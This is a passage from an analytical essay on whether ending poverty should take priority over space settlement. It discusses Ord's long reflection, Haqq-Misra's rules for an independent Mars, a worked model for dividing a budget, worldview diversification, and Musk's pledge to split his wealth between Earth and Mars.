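Ćirković also thinks it arrogant to lecture people who will live centuries from now. He compares the critics to historians who condemned people of the past for failing to meet modern standards. This is a fair complaint about anyone who claims to know the politics of future settlements around other stars, but it does not apply to Traphagan, who criticises people alive now, or to anyone who objects to a mining law passed in 2015.

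He is less convincing when he says that the argument from suffering depends on negative utilitarianism, the minority view that reducing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. Nearly every moral theory counts enormous suffering as very bad. Something like negative utilitarianism is necessary only for the claim that no number of happy lives could make up for that suffering.

Space settlers might take factory farming with them. In Salon's *Musk and JD Vance want to colonize the universe* (2024), Brian Kateman, who runs a non-profit that encourages people to eat less meat, describes billions of hens living in cages with less room than a sheet of paper. He wants humanity to stay on Earth until it is kinder, and he also thinks poverty should take precedence over space. These two aims can conflict because people buy more meat as they escape poverty. The average person in China now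 eats more than ten times as much meat as in the early 1960s. Ending poverty first could therefore mean taking more factory farms into space, unless people also changed how they treat animals.

### Thinking before leaving

Ord proposes a different order in *The Precipice*. Humanity should first reach "existential security", where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. Then it should begin a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best before committing to one. By his estimates, waiting centuries would put almost none of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Caution is warranted because some choices are permanent, such as sending thousands of ships to other stars under bad rules.

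In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a terrible idea. He argued that stopping everyone from leaving or making other irreversible choices for centuries would require something like a world government, which could abuse its power or halt progress. This is a serious objection to an enforced pause but a weaker one to a pause that most people choose, although a single determined group could end a voluntary pause by leaving.

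Ord's long reflection would give people another reason to end poverty early, because someone who spends her days fetching water has little chance to influence a debate about humanity's future. A decision made without people like her would reflect the interests of those who could take part. But poverty could end during the reflection, and a Moon base would not commit anyone to a particular future among the stars. So the plan is a reason to delay only irreversible voyages, which are probably centuries away anyway.

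### An independent Mars

Haqq-Misra, an astrobiologist, thinks that settlement might help cure Earth's inequality. He argues that people know how to solve problems such as climate change, but that these problems, like poverty, persist because people lack the moral insight to act. Profound experiences can change what people value, as when photographs of Earth from space encouraged the environmental movement. A separate civilisation on Mars might produce ideas that nobody on Earth would have.

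He therefore proposes to "liberate" Mars before anyone lands:

1. Settlers would give up their citizenship on Earth and could not represent groups or acquire wealth there.
2. Governments, companies and individuals on Earth could not trade with Mars or interfere in its development.
3. Scientists could exchange research with Mars as long as they did not disturb its development.
4. Only Martians could own land there or decide how to use it.
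5. Anything that settlers brought from Earth would belong to Mars.

Under Haqq-Misra's proposed rules, if SpaceX sent the first crew, the crew would stop answering to the company on arrival. If a Chinese crew came next, the two groups would have to settle any land dispute themselves. Haqq-Misra wants governments to adopt the rules early because he thinks Earth's interests would be very hard to dislodge once established.

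The plan would remove most of the reasons a billionaire or a government might have to pay for a settlement, as he partly admits. It would also leave the settlers dependent on gifts. A settlement might need supplies from Earth for a century, and whoever sent them could demand obedience by threatening to stop. The ban on interference could make other problems worse. If the people who ran the oxygen plant mistreated everyone else, the victims would have no court on Earth to turn to.

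People on Earth would also probably not learn much from Mars. They already have nearly 200 countries to learn from, and they often ignore what works elsewhere. Sri Lanka achieved low child mortality decades ago while it was still poor, yet many countries with similar incomes did not follow its example. A small settlement in a sealed habitat would have even less in common with those countries than Sri Lanka did. Haqq-Misra says he cannot predict what the experiment would teach and that there is "no rush to settle Mars". He thinks the urgent task is to agree on the rules before the first settlers leave.

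## Does either have to come first?

Writing rules for Mars would take almost no money away from helping the poor, so governments could do it now. Money spent on rockets can't be spent on clinics, but a government can usually fund both at once, so it has to decide how much to spend on each.

### Moving money until it does equal good

Most uses of money have diminishing returns. The first million dollars pays for the best opportunities, and later millions go to weaker ones. To do the most good with a fixed budget, a government should therefore move money to wherever the next dollar would do more good, until it would do equal good everywhere.

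Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, explains how the American funder Open Philanthropy applies this rule. Malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019, while cancer killed about 7,420 in rich countries. Preventive malaria drugs cost $5 to $6.50 per child per year. A funder should therefore pay for malaria work until the next dollar there saves no more children than a dollar spent on cancer, and then fund both. Oehlsen adds that no existing charity is rich enough to reach that point.

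The same rule can divide money between poverty and space. Suppose a government has 100 units of money and spends x on poverty and y on expansion, so that x + y = 100. The total good it does is

900 × ln(x) + b × ln(1 + y)

The number b stands for how valuable expansion is. The next unit adds 900 ÷ x if it goes to poverty and b ÷ (1 + y) if it goes to expansion. When poverty gets all 100 units, the next unit there adds 9, and the first unit of expansion would add b. If b is 9 or less, expansion should get nothing. If b is higher, the best split makes the two amounts equal:

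900 ÷ x = b ÷ (1 + y), so y = (100b − 900) ÷ (900 + b)

| Value of b | Best amount for expansion | Best amount for poverty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 98.8 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 90.9 |
| 918 | 50 | 50 |

With b at 5, the government acts as if poverty had strict priority, but only because of these particular numbers. If its budget doubled to 200 units, the next unit spent on poverty would add only 4.5, and expansion would start to get a little money.

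When b is 20, strict priority for the poor is a small mistake. The best split improves on giving them everything by about as much as another half unit of poverty money would. An even split would be far worse, equivalent to throwing away about 45 of the 100 units.

The results also depend on how fast returns diminish. A common guess is that returns are logarithmic, so the value of the next dollar halves each time spending doubles. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy assumed in 2021 that GiveWell's returns fall more slowly, by about 23% with each doubling. On that assumption, a government with 200 units and b at 5 should still give expansion nothing. *Diminishing returns*, an article on an effective altruism site, cites the researcher Michael Dickens, who finds no detectable decline in the returns to work on existential risk.

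A harder problem is that 900 and b have to be in the same units. Open Philanthropy puts health and income on one scale, using logarithmic utility for income, but it does not use that scale for the far future, where most of the claimed value of expansion lies. Nobody has a reliable way to measure b, so the example shows only how the answer depends on it.

### When strict priority would hold anyway

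The rule about the next dollar assumes that enough of one good can always make up for less of another. Someone who thinks subsistence is a basic right denies this, and the example suggests why. If b were a million, which a believer in the total view might consider modest, the poor would get about 0.09 of the 100 units.

Suppose that guaranteeing everyone's subsistence takes 30 units. A government that treats subsistence as a right could set those 30 aside and divide the other 70 by the rule. With b at 20 this changes nothing, because the poor get 98.8 units anyway. The guarantee starts to matter only when b passes about 2,100, so it mainly protects the poor from people who put an enormous value on the far future. A stricter version would forbid spending on space as long as more money could make anyone's food supply even slightly more secure. More money nearly always could, so by the same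 reasoning the government would almost never pay for universities.

A rare opportunity can also justify going first. NASA launched Voyager 2 in 1977, when the outer planets were positioned so that a single spacecraft could fly past all four giants. This happens about once every 175 years, so it made little sense to wait for the next chance. But a two-year-old who is short of food cannot wait either, and the trial in Guatemala suggests that better nutrition before the age of three can raise earnings decades later. An urgent opportunity deserves priority only when delaying the work it displaces would do little harm. Even then, the priority applies to one project, such as Voyager, and not to space exploration as a whole.

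Some projects are useless below a minimum size. *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a zoo would rather have a whole lion or a whole zebra than half of each. In the example, suppose that expansion achieves nothing with fewer than 10 units. Expansion should then get nothing until b reaches 40, rather than 9, and at 40 it should get 10 units at once.

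Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Resource Allocation When Projects Have Ranges of Increasing Returns*, worked out the general case, in which each project's returns first rise and then fall. If the budget is too small for any project to reach the size at which it does the most good per dollar, all the money should go to one project. As the budget grows, it can become best to halve the first project's funding to start a second.

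Their result doesn't favour either aim. In one of their examples, vaccination, the first few doses protect hardly anyone except the people who get them, but vaccinating most of a town can stop an outbreak. The result matters most to small countries and private donors. Malawi, for example, would waste its money by paying for a tenth of a Moon lander that nobody else was going to finish.

The minimum size of space projects is less of a problem for the world as a whole. A self-sustaining city on Mars may need a million people, but much of the work leading up to it consists of small projects, such as raising mice in Martian gravity. Partners can also share the expensive parts. *Public Infrastructure Investments for Space Market Development* (2025) considers crewed space stations where a public agency provides the core systems every operator needs, such as life support, and companies add their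 own modules.

### Rocket engineers and midwives

People who want to pursue both aims often say that not everyone should work on the same thing. Propulsion engineers, for example, lack the skills to be good midwives, so closing a country's space agency would not improve its midwifery.

Money is much easier to move than people. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, the same sum could save about 30 lives at GiveWell's figure of $5,000 per life, whatever she did next. Her skills are a good reason not to cut budgets suddenly, since a team that breaks up takes years to rebuild. They are a weaker reason to keep the same budget for thirty years, because students choose their careers based partly on where the jobs are.

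Extra scientists may also help much more with some parts of poverty than with others. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poorest neighbourhoods. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), he noted that medicine had learned to prevent or cure many deadly diseases, but that there had been little progress in how to teach children.

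The economist Mariana Mazzucato is more hopeful. *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes her view that governments need to direct large missions from start to finish, as they did with Apollo, to solve today's biggest problems. She and Nelson may each be right about different problems. A malaria vaccine, like a Moon landing, has a clear test of success, and researchers can try again when it fails. Success is much harder to define for a school system, and what works in one country may not work in another. So a biologist who studies how plants grow in orbit could probably do useful work on crops for poor farmers, but it is harder to see where a rocket engineer would fit.

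### Unsure which view is right

Someone who can't decide between moral views might divide her money among them. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, does this on a large scale. It uses "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs about what matters and how to achieve it. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists the four that guide its grants: helping people now, preventing global catastrophes, speeding up science and technology, and counting animals as well as humans.

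Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky made the original case for this. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, guessed that giving ten times as much to a cause like farm animal welfare would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, nine of which do 1 unit of good with a tenth of the budget, while the favourite does 5:

- everything on the favourite: 5 × 2 = 10
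- an equal share for each: 5 + 9 = 14

Concentrating on the favourite aim is better only if that aim is more than nine times as good as the others. If there are just two aims, and returns diminish at the same rate throughout, concentrating beats an even split if the favourite is more than about 4.3 times as good as the other.

That range is narrow for the dispute between poverty and space. Under Tarsney's assumptions, one grant could be millions of times as good as the other, in either direction, depending on how long the future lasts. Karnofsky accepts that the calculation fails when one worldview's opportunities are orders of magnitude better. He also sees little sign that returns diminish when cash goes to the very poor. A gift of $100 million shared among everyone in extreme poverty would come to 12 cents each, so a funder who puts the poor first could spend a great deal before having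 to look elsewhere.

Karnofsky also imagines a deal between people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. Whoever ends up with most of the money would spend some of it on the others' causes. By his figures, the rich person gives up at most half of what she could have achieved for her own cause, and everyone else gains far more. The idea is attractive, but a fair version of the deal would have to include the 811 million people in extreme poverty, most of whom would probably ask for food and medicine before a Mars base.

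Coefficient Giving now relies mainly on a different argument. It thinks there is plausibly no neutral scale for comparing worldviews, so it divides money by how credible each one seems rather than by how much would be at stake if it were true. This prevents a view on which 10^30 future lives are at stake from taking the whole budget. The funder admits that it will therefore fail to do the most good by any single standard.

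Sempere (2023) explains in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that giving each worldview a fixed budget can waste money. Suppose a funder gives $1 million a year to saving lives and $1 million a year to experiments for future space settlements. In the first year, each million could save 100 lives or pay for four experiments. In the second year, it could save 200 lives or pay for two experiments. Over the two years, the fixed split would save 300 lives and pay for six experiments. Spending the full $2 million on experiments in the first year and on saving lives in the second would save 400 lives and pay for eight experiments.

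| | Lives saved | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to each, every year | 300 | 6 |
| $2 million to experiments in the first year, $2 million to lives in the second | 400 | 8 |

Both sides do better if they trade. Sempere considers trading a stopgap, because the rate of exchange would depend on who bargains best. He thinks funders should try to estimate the relative value of different causes, but concedes that such estimates are very rudimentary for the far future. Until they improve, trades between budgets seem a reasonable way to avoid the worst waste.

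Dividing money among worldviews provides only limited support for space settlement. None of Coefficient Giving's four worldviews is about settling space, and a donor who sets aside a quarter of her money for the far future may decide that pandemic research is the best use of it. Karnofsky doesn't recommend that people who give $100 or even $100,000 a year spread their donations, because gifts that small hardly use up a cause's best opportunities. Such a donor can reasonably spend her whole donation on malaria nets while hoping that the world as a whole funds some space research.

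### Projects that outlast their founders

A settlement that takes two centuries to build will need money from people who have not been born yet. Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Can Deep Altruism Sustain Space Settlement?*, looked for precedents. Builders took 199 years to finish the Tower of Pisa, and Oxford University has lasted for most of a millennium. But he found few, if any, projects that had kept producing useful knowledge for more than a thousand years.

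He thinks settlement will eventually depend on "deep altruism", which means working to give knowledge to people in the distant future without expecting anything back. For-profit companies may build much of the early infrastructure, but they could give up whenever the returns stop. He wants grants that last for decades and founders who plan for successors from the start.

This is a reason to fund space work steadily, but it doesn't show that the work has to start now. A patient donor could invest the money instead. At 3% a year above inflation, $1 million would grow to about $370 million in 200 years, if nobody diverted it.

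Waiting can even get a spacecraft to its destination sooner. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found that top speeds doubled about every 15 years between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 probe. If that continued, a journey that takes 100 years today would be quickest for people who waited t years, where t makes this total as small as possible:

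t + 100 ÷ 2^(t ÷ 15)

The best wait is 33 years. The journey would then take about 22 years, so the probe would arrive after 55 years instead of 100. Once a journey takes less than about 22 years, further waiting gains nothing.

But speeds double only if engineers keep improving the engines. Heller does not claim that the trend will continue, and it has already stopped for probes leaving the solar system. Nothing has left faster than Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977. If the trend had held, a new probe would now be nearly ten times as fast. So his calculation supports delaying the voyage while paying for engine research.

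Relying on one rich person to pay for the research is risky. In 2016 the technology investor Yuri Milner pledged $100 million to Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to use lasers to push tiny probes to a fifth of the speed of light, fast enough to reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, in about 20 years. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* calls the plan abandoned, and an editorial in the magazine says the project spent only a small fraction of the pledge. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success*, replies that the first phase achieved its aim of looking for problems that would make the plan impossible, and that the project was paused in 2024 and never cancelled. Even if he is right, researchers who had planned on decades of support got about eight years.

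### Musk's half and half

In October 2018, Elon Musk promised to pursue both aims, writing in a post quoted by DaVia that about half of his wealth was meant for Earth's problems and the rest for a self-sustaining city on Mars. The Independent's *Elon Musk reaffirms pledge to build human colony on Mars* reported that he pinned the post to his profile in January 2021, when he became the world's richest person.

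In the worked example, an even split is best only if b is about 918. His suggestion that the whole economy should spend perhaps 1% on life beyond Earth implies that b is about 18. He could reconcile the two by arguing that everyone else spends too little on Mars and that his own money helps make up the difference. But by the rule about the next dollar, he should then put all his money into Mars, because even his whole fortune could not raise the world's spending to 1%. So an even split makes more sense as a compromise between moral views than as a way to do the most good by one standard.

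His giving has been far smaller than the promise suggests. Tronco reports that *Forbes* put his wealth at about $812 billion in November 2026, and that his foundation's gifts in 2025 came to about 0.05% of that. Half of $812 billion would be more than Sahoo and colleagues' estimate of the cost of cutting extreme poverty to 1% for a year, at the old poverty line. However, selling that many shares would lower their price.

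Musk says it is very hard to give money away in ways that really help people. Fore (2026), in *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy ‘very hard’*, contrasts him with MacKenzie Scott, Jeff Bezos's former wife, who gave away $19.2 billion in 2025, nearly fifty times as much as Musk's foundation did. Musk claims that her giving makes the world worse off. Large gifts can do harm, but the trials of cash payments and malaria nets make it hard to believe that Musk has run out of good uses for his money.

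Most of Elon Musk's wealth is in SpaceX and Tesla shares, so he could say that the half for Mars is already invested in SpaceX. But SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and its new owners may not want to pay for a city on Mars that might earn them nothing for a century.
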